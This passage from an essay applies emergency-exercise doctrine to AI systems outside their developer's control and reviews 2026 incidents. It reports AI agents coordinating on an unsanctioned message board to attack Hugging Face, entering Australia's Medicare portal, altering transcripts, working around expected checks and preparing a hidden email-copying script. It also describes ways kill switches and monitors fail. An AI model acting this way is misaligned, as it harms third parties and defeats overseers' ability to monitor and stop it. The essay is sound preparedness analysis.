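The other main gaps were in money and supplies. Participants estimated that manufacturing vaccines alone would cost $6.2 billion, and a special appropriation from Congress could take two months or more. The country couldn't make enough masks, syringes or vaccines, and HHS expected foreign governments to keep their supplies for their own citizens. HHS recommended a $10 billion contingency fund and more domestic manufacturing.

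States didn't know whether to send requests to HHS's regional staff or to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Several sent requests for information that nobody answered during the four days, even after reminders. Government offices that told employees to work from home ran short of laptops and network capacity. Some officials also said their plans for keeping essential services running assumed a short disruption, but a pandemic could last a year or more.

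These findings predate the COVID-19 pandemic. The final report's cover is dated January 2020, but the message setting out the gaps in authority, money and supplies is dated December 9, 2019. The cover of HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise Draft After-Action Report* (2019) is dated October.

The exercise weakens the case against the doctrine. Its main objectives were to "examine", "test" or "further understand" arrangements, and none included a number or a deadline. Evaluators used FEMA-style evaluation guides, but they found the most important gaps by comparing what people did with the federal plans and seeing where the plans lacked guidance or contradicted one another. A large operations-based exercise can evidently produce useful findings without well-founded targets, at least when players have plans to compare with events.

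The exercise's findings applied only partly to COVID-19. The disease came from a coronavirus, so the influenza vaccines in the stockpile were no use against it, and an exercise about distributing them could not have prepared anyone to find a substitute. The shortage of masks and the confusion over leadership, however, did not depend on the type of virus. HHS had also thought a nationwide emergency declaration under the main federal disaster law was unlikely, but President Trump issued one in March 2020.

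The exercise itself may have caused some of the confusion. HHS noted that by the 47th day of a real pandemic, agencies would probably have settled which conference calls to hold. It still expected the same confusion at the start of a real response, which seems right, since the arrangements were new to most of the people using them.

The exercise had no real chance to prevent what followed, because Congress and HHS could not have built mask factories in the few weeks between the final message and the pandemic. But Robert Kadlec, the HHS official who directed the exercise, wrote in that message that the commitment he had seen "will translate into lives saved when we encounter a severe pandemic". The findings did not support such a firm prediction. Clarke warned about this kind of reassurance, although the report is hardly a fantasy document, since the pages after the message list so many failures.

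### Three kinds of missing capability

Crimson Contagion revealed a shortage of factories, a set of untried arrangements and, outside its script, a disease for which nobody had a vaccine. People might call all of these "capability gaps", but they need different remedies:

| Kind of gap | Example | What the doctrine offers | What must come from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known but unbuilt | Factories for masks and syringes | A corrective action with an owner and a place in the multi-year plan | Money and, in some cases, new laws |
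| Built but untested | Remote meetings of senior officials | Drills, functional exercises and full-scale exercises | Scientific trials, if the capability includes a drug or other countermeasure |
| Unknown | A way to contain the factory's compound if foam fails | Seminars, workshops and games, plus tests of shared tasks and of what people do when a plan fails | Research |

Planners who know what capability they need can set a sound target for it before it is built. A hospital that knows roughly how many masks its nurses use in a day can confirm a shortage by counting its stock, without a full-scale exercise. A tabletop exercise may still be worthwhile if it persuades a senior leader to pay for more masks or helps staff decide who goes without until they arrive. After that, HSEEP's usefulness depends on whether anyone follows up on the corrective action, which the federal audits found to be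 the weak point.

The doctrine works best for capabilities that exist but that nobody has tried under pressure. In Crimson Contagion, the National Security Council staff held a remote meeting, and 24 of the 29 invited agencies joined without serious technical trouble. This gave officials evidence that most of them could meet this way. The exercise had not tested a classified discussion, so HHS recommended checking whether the same group could hold one remotely.

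The stockpiled vaccine was harder to classify. The doses existed, so an exercise could test the trucks, the clinics and the order in which people would receive them, but only a medical trial could show whether the doses protected people. Planners can avoid much confusion by treating delivery and effectiveness as separate capabilities, each with its own evidence.

For an unknown capability, the best result of an exercise may be a precise list of questions. Players in a game, for example, can find out which missing facts would change their decisions and so need to be investigated. If a city would evacuate the same streets whether a vapor spread quickly or slowly, it doesn't need to measure the speed first.

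FEMA's guidance on corrective actions is less helpful here because its suggested questions cover changes to plans, organizational structures, management, equipment and training, but not research. Central City could add research by having its fire chief commission a large-scale test of the foam by June.

The four performance ratings need a similar addition. A crew that applies an unproven foam perfectly shouldn't get a U, because it did what the plan required, but a P would mislead the mayor. Evaluators could leave the rating blank and write "no tested method" beside the crew's time.

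A planner can easily put a gap in the wrong row of the table. Central City thought its foam procedure was built but untested, and spent three years testing it with exercises. It should first have asked who had seen the foam stop this compound, and in what quantity. Only a few chemists had seen it work, on a few grams of the compound, so the city still didn't know how to contain a tank of it.

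## Applying the doctrine to an AI system outside its developer's control

Central City thought it had a method that only needed testing, when it didn't yet know what method would work. An AI developer could make the same mistake about stopping one of its own systems. If the system runs only on the developer's machines, staff can stop it by cutting off power or network access, and an exercise can measure how long that takes. But no tested method exists for stopping copies that are running on machines nobody has identified. An exercise that mixed the two problems would teach planners little about either, so they should first split the response into tasks.

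Researchers have only recently begun to apply the doctrine to AI systems outside their developers' control. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) examined how well the US government could detect and respond to AI threats to national security, with loss of control as one of three scenarios. Gruetzemacher (2026) found that there was still very little work on what to do once a system is operating outside human control.

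### Seven tasks and who can order them

The table relies mainly on OpenAI's documents because the company described its response in detail after its AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) attacked another company in July 2026. Other developers may have procedures they haven't published.

| Task | Who can order it | Written procedure | Practice so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | The developer | OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor picks up worrying activity | Real incidents |
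| Confirm | The developer's response staff | OpenAI was still writing its severity levels in August 2026 | Real incidents |
| Notify authorities | The developer | State laws and a European code | A federal tabletop in 2024 covered information sharing |
| Cut access and computing power | The developer on its own systems, and other owners on theirs | OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes | Real shutdowns in July 2026 |
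| Warn affected third parties | The developer | OpenAI was still settling who decides in August 2026 | Real incidents |
| Preserve evidence | The developer and the affected organization | No separate procedure in OpenAI's August plan | Real incidents |
| Restore | The developer | OpenAI reviews each type of work separately | A restart on July 7, four days before the attack |

Developers hold most of the authority, and governments mostly wait to hear from them. In October 2026, a required "kill switch" for advanced AI was still only a proposal in Congress, according to an Axios report that Ya Libnan republished as *AI companies plot "the day after"* (2026). *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report for the research organization RAND, found no clear threshold at which such an incident should trigger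 an emergency response. Without one, a developer and a government could each follow its own plan correctly and still disagree about whether an emergency had begun.

The reporting laws do little to fill this gap. California's Senate Bill 53, passed in 2025, requires developers of the most capable models to report a critical safety incident to Cal OES, the state's emergency agency, within 15 days. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, developers must tell an authority within 24 hours. Loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, though a model's deception of its developer to escape oversight can also count in some circumstances. New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours but does not take effect until January 2027. The European Union's voluntary code of practice sets a deadline for a first report of two days after a serious disruption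 to critical infrastructure and five days after a serious cybersecurity breach.

These rules also lack a common definition of "loss of control." Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) notes that the term appears in both the California law and the European code, but that policymakers have no shared, practical understanding of it.

A government could extend its existing emergency system to cover AI. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) suggests this for China, which has used one national framework for emergencies since the early 2000s. Such a framework is useful because it establishes who is in charge, but it doesn't include a way to stop the AI system.

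### Three unplanned tests

In 2026, several real incidents tested these tasks without any planners. The table gives the dates for three of them.

| Incident | Unauthorized activity | Detection | Notice to the affected party | Containment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 19–20 | July 20 | Began July 20; OpenAI shut down the last known copy of the model on July 29 |
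| OpenAI agent and Australia's Medicare statistics portal | June 19, Australian time | By August 12 | September 10 | Services Australia took the portal offline on September 15 |
| Agents in a UK AI Security Institute evaluation | July | July 28 | No public date | Within an hour of detection |

Hugging Face is a platform where people share AI models and data. OpenAI reported in August that its agents had broken into parts of the platform's systems during an internal test of hacking ability. Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself and announced it on July 16. The next day OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether OpenAI's own data was affected.

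OpenAI's response began on July 19 with an alert about agents interfering with its own infrastructure, not about Hugging Face. Staff traced the activity, found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and made the connection on July 20. They then acted quickly, telling Hugging Face the same day, stopping the tests and informing the public on July 21.

OpenAI missed and failed to act on several warnings in the weeks before the Hugging Face breach, according to Axios (*OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026). In late May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to the hacking test but advised that the test could continue. On July 5, after a shared internal service failed, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of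 it. They took the service offline, saved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. But the leaders responsible for incident response didn't understand the significance of the messages between agents, and OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on July 7.

An evaluator using FEMA's method would therefore record few detection failures before July 7. The failures were in confirming and restoring, because people with the right information didn't pass it to people with the authority to act, and someone approved a restart before anyone understood the problem. Neither failure depended on how clever the agents were, and both resemble Central City's trouble with the evacuation decision. In a tabletop exercise in the spring, participants could have discussed who decides whether to stop a test and what they need to know.

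The results on containment are more mixed. OpenAI stopped the tests within hours, but it took until July 23 to report that all work with that family of models had been shut down, until July 25 to end all training and use of the main model, and until July 29 to find and shut down one more copy. A developer that needs nine days to find every copy on its own machines would probably have much more trouble with copies elsewhere.

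People disagree about whether this was loss of control, though the distinction made no practical difference to Hugging Face. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, called it a "significant loss of control" event, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. Eurasia Review's opinion article *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* puts the recent disclosures on the "lower rungs" of the ladder. If the term requires that the developer can't promptly stop the system, the case is borderline. OpenAI had the means to stop the July tests throughout but didn't use them until July 20, 12 days after agents in those tests reached the internet.

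### An outside check, with limits

OpenAI invited two staff members from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from the research group Redwood Research to study the agents' behavior. They reviewed about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files over six days on OpenAI's premises. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

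The review is better evidence of what the agents did than of how people responded, because it did not cover OpenAI's own investigation or planned fixes. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, though METR says the report notes any redactions important to its conclusions. The investigators had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents they considered often unreliable.

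METR also found that agents had altered small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. FEMA tells evaluators to reconstruct events from several sources. That is good advice here too, but at least one source should be a log that the agents can't access.

### OpenAI's fixes by FEMA's standard

A useful corrective action has an owner, a deadline and a test that shows whether it worked. OpenAI's plan of action contains sensible measures but gives little of this information:

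| Announced fix | Owner | Deadline | Validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitors that page staff about the most severe alerts at any hour | Safety, security and research teams respond | None for full coverage | OpenAI's estimate that the monitors would have paged staff more than a day before the breach |
| Tools to halt tests by type across the company | None named | None | None reported |
| Stricter separation of research systems from the internet | None named | None | First assessments under way; automated tests in development |
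| Clear authority to pause work, warn third parties and approve restarts | OpenAI will specify which teams take part | None | None reported |

OpenAI lists these under "Changes made", although it describes several as still in development. Its internal Safety Advisory Group and a board committee oversee the work, but the plan makes no one accountable if a particular tool is late.

The 30-minute rule is the best of the fixes. It gives staff a task and a time limit, and it makes pausing the default when they are unsure. But it might not have changed the outcome on June 27, because responders knew the activity was real and judged that the test could continue. To validate the rule, OpenAI could show the June 27 evidence to on-call staff who don't recognize it and see whether they pause the test.

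OpenAI's estimate about the monitors is encouraging but is weak validation, because it concerns an incident whose details the company already knew. METR has since called for independent investigations that also assess whether a developer's planned fixes address the root causes, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A full investigation could take weeks or months, so METR also proposes quicker, narrower ones to establish the basic facts.

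### Eighty-four days to an email

The Australian case tested notification. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending entered the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program, without authorization. The portal holds aggregate data. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12, during a review of past agent activity, but didn't email the responsible agency, Services Australia, until September 10. The email arrived 84 days after the breach, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*.

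Documents tabled in parliament show what happened next, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*:

- September 10, 2:42 a.m. OpenAI's email reaches a mailbox for security tips from the public.
- September 11, 2:12 p.m. Staff find it during their daily check.
- September 14. After the weekend, they begin to verify the fault.
- September 15. They confirm it, inform the national cyber intelligence agency at 5:26 p.m. and take the portal offline at 6 p.m.
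- September 19. The prime minister's office and the Australian AI Safety Institute learn of the breach.

OpenAI took 29 days to send a warning it could have sent in August, and the agency took more than five days to act on it. The delay seems to have done little harm, since OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or kept its access. But anyone else could have exploited the same weakness for nearly three months.

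An inexpensive exercise would have revealed several of these faults. A planner could have sent a fictional warning to the mailbox on a Friday night and timed the reply. On September 19, an adviser to the responsible minister asked whether the agency had involved the AI Safety Institute. It hadn't, because staff had treated the breach as an ordinary cyber incident. They could have learned in a seminar that they should inform the institute.

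Information Age's *Govt agencies unprepared for significant cyber incident* reports that auditors had earlier found Services Australia's arrangements for managing cyber incidents only "partly effective". The agency agreed to ten recommendations. In the same audit, the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) reported that 82% of government bodies said they had an incident response plan. These were self-assessments, and having a plan does not show that anyone has tried it.

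In November, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. One is that the government should "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). As with several of the TOPOFF 4 actions, officials need only consider the step. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendations create no reporting duty and set no start date. The government has not published the review's findings, so outsiders can't check whether the recommendations match the causes. It plans a dedicated regulator with "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

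OpenAI published its own framework for reporting misaligned behavior on September 16. Incidents ready for disclosure should become public within six business days, and those needing a minor investigation within 12, according to a news report that an Australian official quoted. For cases affecting a third party, which go on a "Slow Track", OpenAI promises an initial notice "as soon as possible". The company has a reason to delay public disclosure, because announcing a weakness before its owner has fixed it could help an attacker. But that doesn't justify delaying a private warning, which needs its own fixed deadline.

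### Smaller incidents

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, responded much faster. Eurasia Review reports that agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs of a hacking evaluation. Staff noticed unusual data transfers on July 28 and, within an hour, ended the runs and isolated the machines. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access, and its staff controlled the machines, so they didn't have to find out who was responsible or persuade another organization to act. An hour is a reasonable benchmark for that situation, but not for anything larger.

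Two later disclosures include less about response. On October 9, Anthropic described unintended actions by its Claude models, some of them during regular use, including submitting a sensitive form on a real website. It considered the real-world effects minimal. On November 18, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorized recipient, but never ran them. Both companies deserve credit for reporting cases with so little harm, since a system that required reports only after serious damage would miss the warnings that came before the Hugging Face attack.

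### Exercises so far

Governments and researchers have held AI crisis exercises since at least 2024, but the published ones mostly concern policy or conventional cybersecurity. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) held the first federal tabletop with industry on AI security incidents in June 2024, and another later that year. In the June exercise, more than 50 experts spent four hours practicing how to share information and cooperate during a simulated cyber incident involving an AI-enabled system, according to HS Today's *CISA, JCDC, Government and Industry Partners Conduct AI Tabletop Exercise*. The exercise helped prepare for a playbook that CISA published in January 2025. It was useful practice in notifying others about a hacked AI product, but a company whose own AI system is doing the hacking is in a different position.

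RAND has run a series of games called "Day After AGI". AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people across most kinds of work. In each game, players face an acute crisis for national or economic security and recommend a response. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of one scenario, in which players formed a mock Principals Committee of the National Security Council.

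Seven more games, each two hours long, took place between June 2025 and April 2026. Players, including former federal officials, faced a Chinese influence campaign that exploited anger about AI and ended in physical attacks on AI infrastructure. They struggled to identify those responsible in time to respond, and found serious gaps in coordination between federal and state officials. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* recommends incident playbooks, partnerships with AI developers before a crisis, and named leads for campaigns that cross jurisdictions. People caused the crisis in these games, so the findings apply to an AI system acting alone only where the response would be the same, such as when officials need to know whom to call at an AI company.

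Developers hold exercises too, but outsiders know little about them. OpenAI told Axios in October that it conducts "preparedness exercises where teams discuss and work through a range of potential scenarios". FEMA would classify these as discussion-based exercises. Anthropic declined to comment. Axios reported that the industry's planning for a catastrophe focuses mainly on educating members of Congress, which would not stop a system that was still running.

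By early December 2026, no developer or government appeared to have published results from an operations-based exercise in which staff shut down a simulated runaway system and warned the people affected.

### An opponent that is fast or has read the plan

A skeptic could say that such an exercise would teach the wrong lessons because a real AI system might act faster than any controller can send injects. The Hugging Face agents exchanged about 70,000 messages and files in roughly five days, an average of nearly ten a minute, which a controller with a telephone and a spreadsheet couldn't imitate.

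Planners don't have to imitate the AI system's speed. In a game, an umpire can stop the clock, work out what the system would have done in the next hour and then let the players decide. In a drill, the evaluator measures the people, whose slowest steps matter most. OpenAI's staff had weeks of warnings before July 11, and faster controllers would not have changed who knew about them. If an exercise shows that people are too slow for a certain decision, the corrective action is to let software stop the work automatically. OpenAI says it is building this for cases where staff don't answer a page. Staff would have to practice with the automatic stop too, because someone will be tempted to disable it when it interrupts important work.

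The speed of AI systems remains a serious objection to any fixed time limit. Agents in the July tests reached the internet on July 8, about three days before the attack. A shutdown within an hour would have been fast enough then, but another system might attack within minutes.

The system might also read the exercise plan. METR found that the agents had read a published paper about their test and tried to work around a check they expected, though OpenAI hadn't used that check. A system with access to company files could find the scripted events, the names of responders and the after-action report.

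Keeping those documents on a separate system is a sensible precaution, but secrecy can fail. In a better exercise, the developer gives the human red team the response plan and tests whether the plan still works. If the shutdown succeeds only when the opponent doesn't know who can order it, the developer has found a fault in the plan.

A capable AI model used as the opponent might obey a shutdown order during a drill but not later, because, as Somani and colleagues warn, models may behave differently in tests. It might also cause a real incident. A harmless program that starts other programs would be safer and would still test whether staff can find and stop all of them.

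### A program for Central City and a developer

Suppose a developer learns on a Friday night that an AI agent it is testing has entered Central City's public alert system. The developer, its cloud provider, the city and the state could already use this scenario for most of FEMA's seven exercise types. The times in the table are illustrative unless the text gives a source.

| Exercise type | Objective | Standard |
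|---|---|---|
| Seminar | By noon, each organization states which of the seven response tasks it can order | A name, or "nobody", beside every task |
| Workshop | By the end of the day, agree on a one-page procedure for warning the city, with a telephone number that someone answers at night | All four organizations accept the page |
| Tabletop | Given evidence like OpenAI's of June 27, decide within 30 minutes whether to pause the test | OpenAI's 30-minute rule |
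| Game | Identify which decisions would change if the agent had copied itself to machines outside the developer's network | None; evaluators record the decisions |
| Drill | On-call staff stop a harmless test program, and everything it has started, within an hour | The time, and the number of processes that a separate log shows still running |
| Functional exercise | After a warning at night, the city disconnects its alert system without losing the ability to alert 8,000 people within 15 minutes | The city's existing target for public alerts |
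| Full-scale exercise | Find and stop every copy of a system that has spread to machines in several countries | None exists |

The seminar should come first because any item marked "nobody" on its list becomes a subject for the workshop. For example, the city might expect the developer to call the state, while the developer expects the computer company to do it. Both exercises can be run without knowing how the agent behaves.

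In the tabletop, the facilitator should give the evidence to the staff who would receive it in a real incident, not to the head of security, who already knows how the July story ended. A decision to continue isn't automatically wrong, but someone has to write down the reason and take responsibility for it. The game suits the question of copies outside the network because players can try several answers in one day.

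The drill is useful now because people have already carried out the procedure of stopping work on their own computers, though it can still fail. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* mentions a startup that paused its testing after a "kill switch" didn't stop an agent. The Eurasia Review article describes a subtler failure, in which the operator's screen confirms that a system has stopped while another program keeps carrying out that system's orders. The evaluator should therefore check the separate log before recording a time.

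For the functional exercise, the developer sends its warning through the new procedure. The city's night staff should know only that a test could take place that month, and the message should say that it is an exercise so that nobody disconnects the real alert system. Once the staff acknowledge the message, the exercise moves to a simulated copy of that system. They have to prepare a backup before they disconnect anything, because the chemical tank could leak the same night. Evaluators can judge this part with an ordinary guide, since the 15-minute target already exists and has nothing to do with AI.

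The full-scale exercise should come later. Controllers could invent a method for finding every copy and announce that it had worked, which would repeat the mistake with the foam. The last resorts that RAND has studied are also nearly impossible to rehearse. According to 112.ua's *Rand Corporation on the AI disaster response plan*, a secondhand account of a Vox article, they include shutting down the internet, setting off a nuclear electromagnetic pulse and using one AI system to destroy another. Officials could discuss them in a game, but an umpire would have to guess the effects.

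A smaller full-scale exercise could still test the tasks that don't depend on the AI system, such as running the city's services by hand for a day. Evaluators would write "no tested method" beside the task of searching for copies of the system. The developer could then assign an engineer to find out by a fixed date whether the company can list every machine that has run its own test program.
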